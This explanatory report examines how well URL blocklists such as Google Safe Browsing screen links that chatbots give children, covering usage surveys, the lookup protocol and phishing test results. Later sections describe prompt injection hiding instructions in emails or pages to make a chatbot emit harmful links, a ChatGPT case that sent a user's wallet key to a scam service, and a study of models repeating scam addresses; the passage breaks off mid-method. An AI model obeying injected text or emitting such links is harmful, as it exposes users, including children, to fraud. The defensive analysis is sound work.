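# URL blocklists for links that chatbots give to minors, and how well they catch new and invented domains

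## How chatbots come to give children links, and what it means to screen them

A URL blocklist is a list of web addresses judged malicious. Browsers check each address against the list before opening the page and show a warning if it matches. The best-known list is Google's Safe Browsing, which several browsers use against phishing (pages that imitate a bank or a login screen to steal passwords), malware and unwanted software. Engineers designed such lists for links in emails, search results and other websites. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini are a newer source. They often include links in their answers, and some products now open the links themselves. Many of the people asking are under 18, and a list of malicious pages only partly protects them, since a page free of malware can still be unsuitable for a ten-year-old.

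### Addresses, domains and errors

A URL is a full web address, such as the made-up `https://kids.example.com/volcanoes/eruptions?page=2`. The scheme, `https`, sets how the browser and the site exchange data. The host name, `kids.example.com`, identifies the site the browser contacts. The path, `/volcanoes/eruptions`, comes next and picks out a page. Some URLs also have a query string, here `page=2`, which passes along extra details.

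The host name contains the registrable domain, the part that someone can buy, which here is `example.com`. Under some endings it has three parts, as in `example.co.uk`. Its owner can put any words in front of it for free, so `kids.example.com` and `login.example.com` belong to the same owner. An address can therefore start with a trusted name and still belong to a stranger. Whoever bought `quiz-prizes.example`, for instance, also owns `example.com.quiz-prizes.example`. Few adults read host names from the right, and there is no reason to expect children to do so.

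Buying a domain takes minutes. The buyer picks an unregistered name and pays a registrar, a company that sells domain names, about ten dollars a year for a name ending in .com. The registrar reports the sale to the registry, the organisation that keeps the master record for that ending, and the buyer enters the numerical address of a server. For most endings, nobody asks what the buyer plans to put there, though a few, such as .gov, are open only to certain bodies. If an owner stops paying, the name goes back on sale, and old links to it lead to whatever the next owner puts up.

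To open a link, a browser first looks up the host name's numerical address in the Domain Name System, the internet's directory of names. If nobody has registered the domain, the registry's servers reply that the name doesn't exist, and the browser shows an error. No page loads, so the link can't do harm unless someone later registers the domain.

When a chatbot gets an address wrong, an error in the domain is generally more dangerous than an error in the path. If only the path is wrong, the browser still reaches the real site, which usually returns a "page not found" error. A stranger normally can't take over the missing page because the whole site has one owner, except on services that give users their own pages.

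### One homework question, three routes

Suppose a twelve-year-old types: "Why do volcanoes erupt? Give me three good websites for my homework."

The chatbot may answer from memory. A language model writes text, including URLs, in small pieces, picking each one as a likely continuation of what came before. For a famous site, the most likely continuation is usually the real address, because it appeared many times in the training text. For an obscure site, the model may join plausible pieces into something like `volcano-facts-for-kids.example`, which looks right but which nobody has registered. The chatbot doesn't contact the web when it answers this way, so it may also give an address that was correct in the training text but has since gone dead or changed hands.

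The chatbot may instead copy the link from text it is given. In a web search, the software around the model sends a query to a search engine and gives the model the titles, excerpts and addresses that come back. The model then writes an answer and attaches some of the addresses as sources. The AI summaries at the top of Google's results work broadly like this. A chatbot can also repeat links from a worksheet that the pupil has uploaded. A search engine has visited the pages in its index at some point, which rules out most invented domains, but those pages may still be unsafe because attackers get pages into search results too. A search engine may never have visited a page linked from a worksheet.

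On the third route, the child asks an agent to do the whole task, such as "Find a good site on volcanoes and fill in my worksheet." An agent is an AI system that opens pages and acts on them itself. It runs a search, loads a page, perhaps follows a link to another, and returns the completed worksheet. The child may never see a URL, so nobody has a chance to notice an odd domain name, and any check has to run before the agent requests the page. If the agent runs on the provider's computers, the URL never passes through a filter on the child's laptop or the school's network.

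The child cannot easily tell memory from search. Either way the result is a link under a paragraph about magma.

### How many children use these tools

The figures here are self-reported by children in surveys. The fullest are in *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), for which the US nonprofit Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. AI summaries in search results were the most common form of AI, used or interacted with by 75% of the children. Chatbots came next at 67%. Chatbot use rose with age, from 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds to 71% at ages 13 to 15 and 77% at 16 and 17.

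The volcano question is typical. Among the children who used AI at all, 85% had used it for schoolwork, 48% at least weekly and 21% every day. For help with homework, 23% of all the children and 38% of 16- and 17-year-olds said they would turn to a chatbot before any person.

Common Sense Media's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), published in October, reports a separate survey of 1,211 children that found somewhat lower use among the youngest. In it, 36% of 9-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used a chatbot or an AI companion (a chatbot that plays the part of a friend). Among 9- to 12-year-olds the figure was "almost half", compared with 58% in March. The difference may come from the questions, since the October survey asked about AI in children's free time and could miss those who use chatbots only in class.

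British numbers are higher still, at least for older children. The headline of *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, refers to 11- to 17-year-olds. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reports that 81% of them had used a chatbot in the previous six months, against 64% of adults, and that 35% of the children who used chatbots did so daily. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) gives earlier American figures, from autumn 2025, when more than half of 13- to 17-year-olds had used chatbots to find information and more than half had used them for schoolwork.

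These percentages are shares of children, so they don't measure how many links a child receives from a chatbot in a week or how many the child opens.

In the March survey, 78% of the children who used AI did so on their own device, 44% on a school computer or tablet and 26% on a shared family device (they could name several). Among those aged 9 to 12, 47% used a school device. A school's web filter or a parent's browser setting therefore covers only some of children's AI use.

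Of the children who had used chatbots, 17% said that one had shown or told them something that was not OK or not meant for their age, and only a third of those had told a trusted adult. The question was not specifically about links. But blocklists rely partly on user reports, and if children are as quiet about bad links as they are about bad answers, pages seen mostly by children will be slow to be added through those reports.

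### Which products let them in

Most large chatbots set a minimum age of 13. ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity all have this limit in their terms, according to *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), a study of how chatbots enforce age limits. The October survey suggests that many younger children use chatbots anyway, since more than a third of 9-year-olds already use chatbots or companions.

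Google also makes an official exception for Gemini by letting parents switch it on for children under 13 through Family Link, its parental-control app, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Common Sense Media's *Gemini Under 13* calls this the first major chatbot intended for that age group. Accounts for ages 13 to 17 automatically get a different version, according to Common Sense Media's *Gemini with Teen Protections*.

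Since August 2026, OpenAI has by default placed anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17, or whom its system estimates to be under 18, in a teen version of ChatGPT (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the estimate draws on signals such as the general topics of conversation, the times of day when someone uses the account and how long the account has existed, and the method is "not perfect". Common Sense Media points out that children can also use ChatGPT without signing up. It is unclear how well protections that depend on an account reach these children.

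The safeguards OpenAI lists for teenagers concern subject matter: graphic violence, risky viral challenges, sexual or romantic roleplay, and extreme dieting. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Teens* describes study tools, break reminders and quiet hours, but does not mention whether links are checked more strictly for teenagers than for adults.

The other products differ mostly in how much say a parent has:

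- Copilot requires users to be 13, or older in some countries, and Microsoft names homework help among its uses for teenagers.
- Grok, from xAI, is open from 13, but users under 18 need a parent's permission, by the summary of its terms in ConductAtlas' *Minimum Age Requirement and Parental Consent*.
- Claude, from Anthropic, requires users to be 18, by the same tracker's *Minimum Age and COPPA Compliance*.
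- Meta AI stays available to teenagers whatever their parents prefer. When Meta announced controls over its AI characters in October 2025, Fortune (2025) carried the company's statement that parents would not be able to turn off the assistant itself.

Age limits matter least for AI answers in search, which children see without choosing to use a chatbot. Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* reports that parents and schools cannot switch off Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above the results) or AI Mode (a chat-like form of search). Google replied that parents can turn off search altogether. A user can also choose to see only web links, which removes the AI answer.

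### Measuring a screen

Screening a link means deciding, before the page loads, whether to let it through. Two rates describe how well a filter does this. The catch rate is the share of harmful links it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless links it flags. Both are needed to judge a filter, because one that blocks the entire web has a catch rate of 100% but also a false alarm rate of 100%.

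Even a low false alarm rate can cause problems, because most links are harmless. If 100 of 100,000 links are harmful, a screen with a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1% stops 90 harmful links and 999 harmless ones. More than nine in ten of its warnings are wrong, and a child who keeps seeing warnings on ordinary homework pages may learn to ignore them.

A single catch rate also hides a good deal, because harmful links are of different types and a screen can be strong on one and useless on another. Four types matter here:

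- Known malicious: phishing or malware pages that have been up long enough for someone to find and report them.
- Newly registered: malicious pages on domains that somebody bought days or weeks ago, with little or no record to judge them by.
- Invented: domains that a model wrote although nobody had registered them. They are harmless at first, and count as harmful links once somebody buys the name and puts a harmful page there.
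- Unsuitable but not malicious: pornography, gambling, pages that encourage self-harm and the like, on sites that attack nobody's computer.

The types can overlap. For example, when an attacker buys a domain that a model invented, that domain is also newly registered. Each harmful link counts toward only one type, and an invented domain still counts as "invented" after someone buys it.

The overall catch rate is then a weighted average:

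overall catch rate = sum over link types of (share of harmful links of that type × catch rate for that type)

Every number in the table below is hypothetical. They describe a blocklist that is excellent at its proper job, screening the links of an imaginary group of children. The shares add up to 100%.

| Link type | Share of harmful links | Catch rate for the type | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
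| Known malicious | 20% | 95% | 19.0 points |
| Newly registered | 15% | 30% | 4.5 points |
| Invented | 5% | 10% | 0.5 points |
| Unsuitable but not malicious | 60% | 0% | 0 points |
| All harmful links | 100% | | 24.0% |

The list catches 95% of the known malicious pages it is meant to catch, but 24% of all the harmful links these children meet. Catching every known malicious page would raise that 24% by one percentage point. Adding a content-category filter, which sorts sites by subject, would raise it by thirty points even if the filter caught only half of the unsuitable pages.

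A blocklist's catch rate depends on the mix of links it is tested on as well as on the list itself. Suppose a tester tried the same list on links from office email, where 80% of the harmful links were known malicious pages, 15% were newly registered, 5% were invented and none were of the last type. The list would then catch 81%. A published catch rate therefore applies to children's chatbots only if the tester used a similar mix of links, or reported a rate for each type so that others can recalculate the total for the chatbots' mix.

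## How a Safe Browsing lookup reaches its verdict

A Safe Browsing lookup checks only whether Google has listed an address, or a part of the site that contains it, as dangerous. Browsers normally do this without sending Google the address, which makes the procedure longer than searching a list. The current procedure is version 5. Mozilla's *Firefox Security Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q3* (2025) refers to the "upcoming decommissioning" of the version 4 server.

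### Turning a link into hashes

Many spellings of an address can lead to the same page, so the browser first normalises the URL using the rules in Google's *URLs and Hashing*. It removes the `#` and anything after it, lowercases the host name, removes stray dots and doubled slashes, and decodes characters written as percent codes. For example, `https://Help.KidsClub.example//reset/./login.html?x=1#top` becomes `https://help.kidsclub.example/reset/login.html?x=1`.

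Next, the browser ignores the scheme and forms expressions from the address, each combining a version of the host name with a version of the path. The host versions are the full name and up to four shorter ones, starting from the registrable domain. The path versions are the exact path with the query string, the same path without it, and up to four folders, starting from the root. With up to five hosts and six paths, there are at most 30 expressions.

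The made-up address above has two hosts and four paths, which gives eight expressions:

1. `help.kidsclub.example/reset/login.html?x=1`
2. `help.kidsclub.example/reset/login.html`
3. `help.kidsclub.example/`
4. `help.kidsclub.example/reset/`
5. `kidsclub.example/reset/login.html?x=1`
6. `kidsclub.example/reset/login.html`
7. `kidsclub.example/`
8. `kidsclub.example/reset/`

Google's own example, `a.b.com/1/2.html?param=1`, has the same shape and also produces eight.

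The expressions let Google block a page, a folder or a whole domain with one entry. If Google lists `kidsclub.example/`, every page on every host under that domain matches. An entry for `help.kidsclub.example/reset/login.html` is much narrower, and an attacker can escape it by renaming the file.

The browser then runs each expression through SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into a 32-byte number called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and a small change in the text gives a completely different one. In examples from Google's *Local Database*, the hash of `a.example.com/` begins with 291bc542 and that of `b.example.com/` with 1d32c508. Those eight characters represent the first four bytes, called the hash prefix, and the browser sends Google only this prefix.

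A four-byte prefix has about 4.3 billion possible values. Far more addresses are possible, so many addresses share each prefix, and Google can't tell from one prefix which page somebody is opening. Eight prefixes from the same address reveal more than one does, so the protocol lets a browser send them in separate requests or mix in random ones.

### The lookup step by step

Chrome uses what Google calls real-time mode. By the procedure in Google's *Real Time Mode*, the browser does the following:

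1. It looks for the eight full hashes in the Global Cache, a list of likely-benign sites stored on the device. If any of the eight is there, the result is UNSURE, and the browser turns to a list of threats that it has also downloaded.
2. If none is there, it looks through its recent answers from Google. A remembered threat that matches gives UNSAFE at once. The browser drops any prefix that a recent answer already covers.
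3. It sends the remaining four-byte prefixes to Google's server.
4. The server returns the full hash of every listed threat that begins with one of those prefixes, along with the type of threat and a time limit for remembering the answer.
5. The browser compares these full hashes with its own eight. Any match gives UNSAFE, and otherwise the result is SAFE.

Suppose Google has listed `kidsclub.example/reset/` as a phishing folder. The browser finds nothing in the Global Cache or its recent answers, so it sends eight prefixes. The server returns two full hashes. One belongs to an unrelated site whose hash shares a prefix, and the browser ignores it. The other equals the hash of expression 8, so the verdict is UNSAFE and the browser shows a warning. If the server had returned only the unrelated hash, the verdict would have been SAFE.

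UNSURE usually means that a site is probably safe. Google's *Safe Browsing API*, the machine-readable definition of the service, describes a site in the Global Cache as "likely safe enough for general browsing". To save time, the browser doesn't query the server about such sites. A single matching expression is enough to skip the server, so if `kidsclub.example/` were in the Global Cache, the browser would check every page on that domain only against the downloaded list. It would miss a phishing page that a hacker planted there five minutes ago until at least the next download.

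Stored answers can also be out of date. Google's *Method*, the reference page for the server request, requires browsers to store empty answers too, and lets them extend the storage time to up to 24 hours. During that time, the same device can keep treating an address as SAFE after Google has listed it.

### An address that nobody has registered

The invented homework site from the volcano question, `volcano-facts-for-kids.example`, has no subdomain, folder or query string, so it yields one expression, `volcano-facts-for-kids.example/`. The browser hashes this expression and finds no match in the Global Cache, since Google has no reason to list a nonexistent site as benign. It then sends the first four bytes of the hash to the server, which returns an empty answer or perhaps the full hash of an unrelated threat that starts with the same four bytes. In either case, the browser finds no matching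 full hash and returns the verdict SAFE.

The procedure never queries the Domain Name System, so the browser reaches this verdict without checking whether the site exists. Google's documentation explains SAFE as "deemed safe by Google Safe Browsing", but the steps establish only that no entry matched. A harmless museum page, an invented domain and a phishing page that went up two minutes ago can all get the same result.

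The mistake does a child little harm as long as the link leads nowhere. But a chatbot that ran this check before displaying its answer would let the link through, and the domain would not yet be on the blocklist if someone later bought it. A chatbot provider could catch the missing site with a separate query to the Domain Name System, but only while the name is unregistered.

### Three modes, and what happens when a request fails

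Google's *Local List Mode* and *No Storage Real Time Mode* describe two other lookup modes that Google offers. These modes differ from real-time mode in what the device stores and how often it contacts the server.

| Mode | Stored on the device | When it contacts the server | If the request fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Global Cache, threat lists, recent answers | When the address is not in the Global Cache and recent answers do not settle it | UNSURE, then the local-list check |
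| Local-list | Threat lists, recent answers | Only when a prefix matches the downloaded list | SAFE |
| No-storage | Recent answers only | Whenever recent answers do not settle it | SAFE |

In local-list mode, the browser must check with the server before it warns anyone, because the downloaded threat lists hold only hash prefixes, which can match by accident. If a list held 4.3 million prefixes, about a thousandth of all possible ones, a harmless expression would match by chance about once in 1,000 tries. A harmless link with eight expressions would match about once in 125, so without the server check, about 0.8% of such links would trigger false alarms. The Global Cache stores full hashes, so a dangerous page is very unlikely to match one by chance.

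All three modes can let a listed page through when the browser can't reach the server. Real-time mode falls back on the downloaded list, but a match there triggers another request, and if that also fails, the result is SAFE. A page can therefore match the threat list on the child's own device and still open without a warning, unless the browser has cached the threat's full hash from a recent response.

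This matters only when the connection works but the checking service doesn't, because without a connection the page won't load either. That could plausibly happen on school networks. Chrome sends its real-time requests through a relay run by Fastly, another company, which hides the user's IP address from Google. When Google introduced the system in March 2024, it warned that businesses might have to explicitly allow traffic to the relay, and that Chrome would otherwise go back to checking the downloaded list. A school firewall that blocks the relay would have the same effect, and pupils would see no difference except when a warning failed to appear.

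A chatbot provider that runs the lookup on its own servers can be stricter. It could withhold any link when Safe Browsing doesn't respond, but then the chatbot's answers would have no links whenever the service was down.

Two children can also click the same link and get different results because their browsers use different modes. Chrome checks in real time by default. Firefox began moving to the local-list mode of version 5 in January 2026, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Release Notes* (2026), so a new phishing page that Chrome already blocks may still open in Firefox until the browser next updates its list.

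### Why Google moved to real-time checks

Until 2024, Chrome's standard protection relied on the downloaded list. In Google's *Browse safely with real-time protection on Chrome*, Li and Bawa (2024) wrote that the browser updated this list every 30 to 60 minutes, while the average malicious site existed for less than 10 minutes. Many sites therefore appeared and disappeared between updates. Li and Bawa expected real-time checks to block 25% more phishing attempts.

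The list had also become too large for some devices. A list on Google's server can be as long as necessary, and Google can add sites as soon as it discovers them.

The ten-minute figure seems to be older than the announcement. Google's developer guide *Migration From V4* gives a similar figure for 2021, when 60% of the sites that delivered attacks lasted less than 10 minutes. In May 2025, Google's *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025) repeated that the average malicious site lasts less than 10 minutes. This may well still be true, but the repetition is weak evidence that Google measured it again.

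The migration guide also attributes around 25–30% of missed phishing protection to stale data and says version 4 programs typically take 20 to 50 minutes to get the newest list. This figure is a share of the misses, whereas the 25% in the announcement is an increase in what Chrome blocks. If Google measured both on the same attacks, and real-time checks fix all the staleness, the old lists caught only a little over half of those attacks. This is a rough inference, and direct measurements of catch rates are a better guide. Google's figures cover Chrome and Safe Browsing as a whole, not children or chatbot links specifically.

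Even a fully up-to-date list leaves out unsafe sites that Google hasn't yet found. Google acknowledged in 2024 that real-time checks in the standard mode stop only sites it has "already confirmed to be unsafe". Its optional Enhanced Protection mode adds classifiers to catch others. More than a billion people use that mode, and *Defending 1 billion Chrome users with Enhanced Protection* (Ackerman and Li, 2025) reports that it makes them twice as safe from phishing and other scams as the standard mode. The paper doesn't give the underlying catch rates, so readers can't tell how many attacks still get through.

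### What Google lists

Version 5 has four types of threat:

- Malware: software designed to harm a device, its other software or its users.
- Social engineering: pages that pretend to act for someone else in order to trick visitors. Phishing belongs here.
- Unwanted software: programs that break Google's rules for software without being malware.
- Potentially harmful applications: a category for Android apps.

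None of the four covers pages that are unsuitable but not malicious, which is why the hypothetical table of catch rates shows 0% for those pages. Faster updates would not raise that figure.

A match doesn't always lead to a warning. Google can mark an entry as a trial that browsers must not act on, or as applying only to frames, which are pages embedded in other pages.

### Who may use the lists

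The free service is for non-commercial use, which Google's *Permitted Use* defines as "not for sale or revenue generating purposes". A chatbot sold by subscription doesn't qualify unless its maker has a separate agreement. Google directs commercial developers to Web Risk, a paid service built on the same technology.

Web Risk's prices depend on how much the developer reveals to Google. Under the rates in Google's *Web Risk*, looking up a full, readable URL is free for the first 100,000 calls a month and then costs $0.50 per 1,000. A lookup by hash prefix costs $50 per 1,000, but downloading the lists is free. For a chatbot that writes a million links a month, the options work out roughly as follows:

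- Sending every URL in readable form costs $450.
- Sending a hash lookup for every link, at one call each, costs $50,000.
- Checking a downloaded list first, and asking Google only about matches, costs about $400 if one link in 125 matches by chance, as in the example above.

The cheap options therefore give up either privacy or freshness. Privacy matters because a URL's query string can contain a child's search terms or user name. Google's *Terms of Service* also allow Google to improve its products using URLs that developers submit through the free service's readable lookup, and to share those URLs with third parties.

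The same terms forbid developers from blocking or warning about a listed page unless they have received updated information from Google in the past 30 minutes, so a school software company can't block pages using a list it downloads only once a week.

Google also requires developers to qualify warnings with terms such as "suspected" or "possible", and to tell users that the service can miss dangerous sites and flag safe ones. This wording is accurate, but a nine-year-old may not know what to do when a page is described as "potentially" dangerous.

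Some companies already use Web Risk to screen links in text that other people write, which is similar to screening links in a chatbot's replies. On Google's page for the service, a security engineer at Reddit says it helped remove tens of thousands of posts containing harmful URLs.

### Where a chatbot can run the check

A provider can check a link when the chatbot writes it, when the user clicks it, or when an agent fetches it.

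Checking links as the model writes them keeps a bad link off the screen. This adds little delay, since the software can look up the first link while the model writes the next paragraph. Only a link near the end of the answer has to wait for the server. The free service accepts up to 50 readable URLs in one request, more than most answers contain.

The verdict from an early check can become outdated before a pupil opens the link. A pupil may get a reading list on Monday and open it on Thursday, and in between Google may list one of the sites or a domain may change hands. Redirects, which send the browser from one address to another, are also a problem. A lookup of a short link tests only that link, even if it leads to a phishing page on a different domain. Google allows developers to check the destination too, but they have to follow the redirect to find it.

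Checking a link when the user clicks it uses the newest information and covers only links that people open, but the user must wait for the server's answer before the page appears. Chrome reduces the wait by first consulting the Global Cache and its own recent answers. In 2024 Google was also preparing to let pages load during the check, which removes the delay but means a dangerous page may appear briefly.

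Chatbot providers get much of this protection without building it themselves, because Chrome and Firefox run their own lookup when a child clicks a link. If the provider also uses Google's lists, the browser's lookup mainly repeats the provider's check at a later time. It can catch a site that Google listed in between, but not one that Google has never detected.

An agent needs a separate check for every page, including redirects and the links it follows on its own. If each lookup took a tenth of a second (a hypothetical figure), an agent that opened 40 pages for a worksheet would spend four seconds on lookups. That's tolerable in a task that may take minutes, and a downloaded list would remove most of the delay. Letting a page load during the check is riskier for an agent than for a person, because the agent may read the page and begin to act on it before the verdict arrives. OpenAI's agents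 use a different kind of check, based on whether a URL is already publicly indexed.

### Chatbots that check their links

*Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (Google, 2025) describes a check on links as the chatbot writes its answer. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions for an AI system in an email, document or web page, which can lead the chatbot to include a harmful link in its answer. Gemini detects suspicious URLs using Safe Browsing and removes them. In Google's example, a user asks for a summary of an email thread that contains an unsafe URL, and the summary shows "suspicious link removed" in its place. Gemini also refuses to display images from outside addresses, because loading such an image can leak data to whoever runs the server.

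This is a real protection for a child with a hacked worksheet or a scam email, and it covers both the Gemini app and Gemini inside Google's office products. But Google's examples involve links already in the user's material, and it is less clear how the check treats addresses that Gemini writes from memory. If detection depends only on the lists, an invented domain will pass. Google doesn't report how often the system removes a link, or whether it is stricter for under-13s' accounts. Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*, a help page for the consumer app, adds that Gemini may show a warning, leave the suspicious part out of its answer, or use none of the material.

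Microsoft took the opposite approach with Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, its chatbot for organisations. In *SafeLinks Protection for Links Generated by M365 Copilot Chat and Office Apps*, Gandhi (2025) announced that the product would stop redacting links found in the material behind an answer and would instead check a link's reputation when somebody clicks it. Customers who pay for Microsoft's security package get its Safe Links service, which also gives their security staff a record of clicks on malicious links. Everyone else gets a simpler reputation check. A dangerous link can therefore stay visible in the answer, and a pupil who copied it into another program would bypass the check. Gandhi's announcement covers only the workplace product, so it doesn't show how the consumer Copilot that teenagers use at home handles links.

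Developers can add a similar filter to chatbots they build. Google's *Model Armor* describes a paid service, with a free tier, that detects malicious URLs in the user's prompts and the model's responses. A company making a homework helper could put it between the model and the pupil. Google's *Model Armor release notes* list a fix on March 26, 2026 to improve the detection of malicious URLs and reduce false alarms, but don't give the error rate before or after.

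## Known malicious pages: how much the lists catch, and how often models repeat them

The most useful figures on how much blocklists catch come from outside testers, who open live phishing pages in several browsers and count the warnings. All the rates in this section come from automated tests, none of which used a child's account or tried to copy the questions children ask.

### Browsers against live phishing pages

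AV-Comparatives, a laboratory that tests security software, tried 250 live phishing URLs and 250 harmless ones in six browsers between November 1 and 11, 2025 (*Anti-Phishing Comparative Test*, 2025). Chrome, with Safe Browsing on, blocked 41% of the phishing pages. Edge blocked 65%, Firefox and Opera each blocked 74%, and the browsers from the antivirus companies Avast and Norton each blocked 85%.

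The laboratory also tested nine antivirus and VPN products in Chrome, with Safe Browsing switched off so that only the added product could block anything. Avast and Norton caught 95%, ESET 90% and NordVPN 89%. Dr. Web caught 38%, slightly less than Chrome's own Safe Browsing does. Security software on a child's laptop may therefore help a lot or hardly at all, depending on the brand.

No browser or product blocked any of the 250 harmless pages. That is a good result, but with so few pages, the true false alarm rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, more than nine in ten warnings were wrong in the earlier example of 100,000 links. The harmless pages may also have been an easier test than a little-known volcano site would be. AV-Comparatives' *Anti-Phishing Test Methodology* describes checking for false alarms on popular sites that ask for a login, above all online banks.

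At least three vendors, which AV-Comparatives doesn't name, supported the comparison. AV-Comparatives publishes the series under *Single Product Tests and Reviews*, a section mainly for commissioned work. It chose the test dates and told no vendor in advance, which makes it hard for vendors to prepare. Still, companies that sell security software have an interest in tests that show browsers doing badly without it.

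The same report gives results for all four tests of 2025. *Microsoft Edge* (2026), a blog post, adds browser figures for the next test, in January 2026. A NordVPN press release (2026) confirms the January test's dates and its 250 phishing URLs, but not the browser figures.

| Browser | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 70% | 63% | 50% | 41% | 72% |
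| Edge | 73% | 71% | 68% | 65% | 70% |
| Firefox | 70% | 72% | 76% | 74% | 75% |
| Opera | 45% | 53% | 72% | 74% | 74% |

If the blog's figures are right, Chrome's catch rate fell for a year and then rose from 41% to 72% in two months. Chance can't explain this, since the margin of error on 250 pages is about six points either way. Either Chrome changed, or the laboratory's sample or set-up did. Each figure covers a single fortnight, so neither can be taken as Chrome's general catch rate.

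The security products have been more consistent. TechRadar's *NordVPN's antivirus tool blocks 94% of phishing sites in latest independent test* (2026) reports that NordVPN caught 94% of phishing sites in the August 2026 test with no false alarms, placing third behind Avast and Norton.

### Norn Labs and the 16% figure

Norn Labs, which has its own phishing detector, published a much lower figure in February 2026. Safe Browsing had flagged 41 (16%) of 254 phishing pages the company had confirmed. Many of the 254 pages were on trusted hosting platforms.

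jdup7 (2026) posted the report to Hacker News, a forum for programmers, under the title *Google Safe Browsing missed 84% of confirmed phishing sites*. Within an hour, other users were picking at the method. One asked how the company had arrived at roughly 250 addresses when, by that user's guess, tens of thousands of malicious sites appear every month. It's a fair question, though the small number is the lesser problem. If the 254 pages were a random sample of all phishing, the true rate would probably lie between 12% and 21%, which is precise enough to be alarming. The selection matters more. If a company collects pages with its own detector, for instance, the sample will be rich in pages that this detector is good at finding and that its competitors may not be.

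Another forum user, answering a question about errors, put the false alarm rate at 100%. One comment is weak evidence, but the false alarm rate matters because the catch rate alone isn't enough to judge whether a detector is fit to screen a child's homework links.

The 16% figure is evidence that Safe Browsing misses most pages of some kinds, but it is poor evidence of how well Safe Browsing catches phishing overall.

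### Why the results differ so widely

Other tests widen the range further. In 2022 the British consumer group Which? tried 800 newly discovered phishing sites, and Chrome blocked 28% of them on Windows and 25% on a Mac, according to The Star's *Research* (2022). An older test by NSS Labs, another testing firm, had Chrome at 86.9% and Edge at 95.5%. (Microsoft hosts a copy of that report, in which its own browser came first.)

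Much of the spread in results probably comes from the age of the pages tested. AV-Comparatives tests each address as soon as it arrives, because phishing sites may last only hours. NSS Labs added new addresses daily and kept testing the old ones for as long as they were reachable and still phishing, so a browser that missed a page at first could get credit for blocking it later. Suppose 100 pages all stay up for five days, and a list catches 30 of them when they go up and 90 from the next day on. A tester who checks only at the start reports 30%, while one who also checks on each of the next four days reports an average of 78%. Both figures are correct, but the first is closer to the experience of someone who clicks on a fresh link.

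Testers also differ in which pages they collect. AV-Comparatives takes its phishing URLs from spam emails and a web crawler. It counts only pages that impersonate somebody or trick visitors into giving up sensitive information, and it leaves out fake shops, investment fraud, technical-support scams and romance scams. Its tests could therefore include a copy of a game's login page but probably not a page that promises free game currency and leads to endless ads, though a child may be more likely to encounter the latter.

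The tests also measure different things. Norn Labs counted pages that Safe Browsing had flagged, while AV-Comparatives tested whole browsers. Chrome also examines pages on the user's device for signs of phishing and sends what it finds to Safe Browsing, as the three-year study *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* describes. A chatbot provider that queries Google's list from its own servers gets only the list, so its catch rate could be lower than that of a browser using the same list.

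Firefox's lead over Chrome in November 2025 is hard to explain. Firefox relies mainly on Google's lists, yet it caught 74% and Chrome caught 41%. Firefox was still using downloaded lists at the time, so it should have done slightly worse than Chrome, which checked in real time. When Which? also found Firefox well ahead, Google objected that browsers with the same technology were "highly unlikely" to differ much. That is a good objection, but two testers found the same order three years apart, which makes a single testing error a less likely explanation. In January 2026 the gap was three points, about what you would expect from two browsers that share a list.

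### Malicious pages on trusted platforms

Free website builders, form makers and file-sharing services often host all their customers' pages on one domain. Some give each customer a host name, such as `win-prizes.sitebuilder.example`, and others give each a folder, such as `sitebuilder.example/win-prizes/`. A phisher can open an account in minutes, and the new page is on an old domain with a good reputation.

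Google could block every such page with a single entry, `sitebuilder.example/`, but that entry would also block a bakery's menu and a class's science project. AV-Comparatives would count it as a false alarm. In its own example, a browser should block a phishing page in one user's folder on lycos.com, but not lycos.com itself. Google therefore has to list the customer's host, the customer's folder or the single page, and an attacker who loses one of these can open another free account in a few minutes. If the attacker has bought a domain instead, one entry blocks every page on it, and a replacement costs about ten dollars.

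File-sharing services are worse still, because each document typically has its own long random path. Listing one document does nothing about an identical copy.

Real-time checks may also help less on these platforms. If a popular platform's domain is in Chrome's Global Cache, Chrome gives a new phishing page there only the slower check against the downloaded list.

The share of pages hosted on shared platforms can therefore greatly affect a list's measured catch rate. For example, a hypothetical list that catches 50% of phishing pages on domains the attackers bought and 5% of those on shared platforms would catch 45.5% overall if 10% of the sample were on shared platforms, but 23% if 60% were. This effect may explain part of the gap between Norn Labs' result and the others.

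A school can't easily block these platforms entirely, because teachers and pupils use them too. The company that runs the platform can delete a malicious page, which protects everyone whichever blocklist their browser uses, but someone has to report the page first.

### Models that repeat scam addresses

A blocklist helps a chatbot only if the chatbot produces addresses on the list. This can happen without an attacker in the conversation, because models learn from web text that includes scam sites.

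*Poisoned at Scale* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) opens with a real case from November 2024, in which a ChatGPT user asked for a program to buy a cryptocurrency token on pump.fun, a trading site with no official interface for such programs. ChatGPT wrote code that sent the private key of the user's wallet to a fraudulent service claiming to offer one, and the user lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes of running it. The scammers had spread documentation for the service across GitHub, Medium and other sites that programmers trust, and had worded it much like a buyer's request.

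To find out how common this was, Chen and colleagues built an automated test, which the later version of the paper, for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, calls Scam2Prompt. It works in four steps:

1. Start from two public blocklists of scam sites, one with 187,555 addresses from the wallet maker MetaMask and one with 119,828 from the security company PhishFort. Keep the 28,570 pages that still load and have readable text.
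2. Give each page's text to a language model, and have it write short programming requests that might lead someone to that page.
3. Give the requests, about 265,000 in all, to four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3. Extract every URL from the programs they write.
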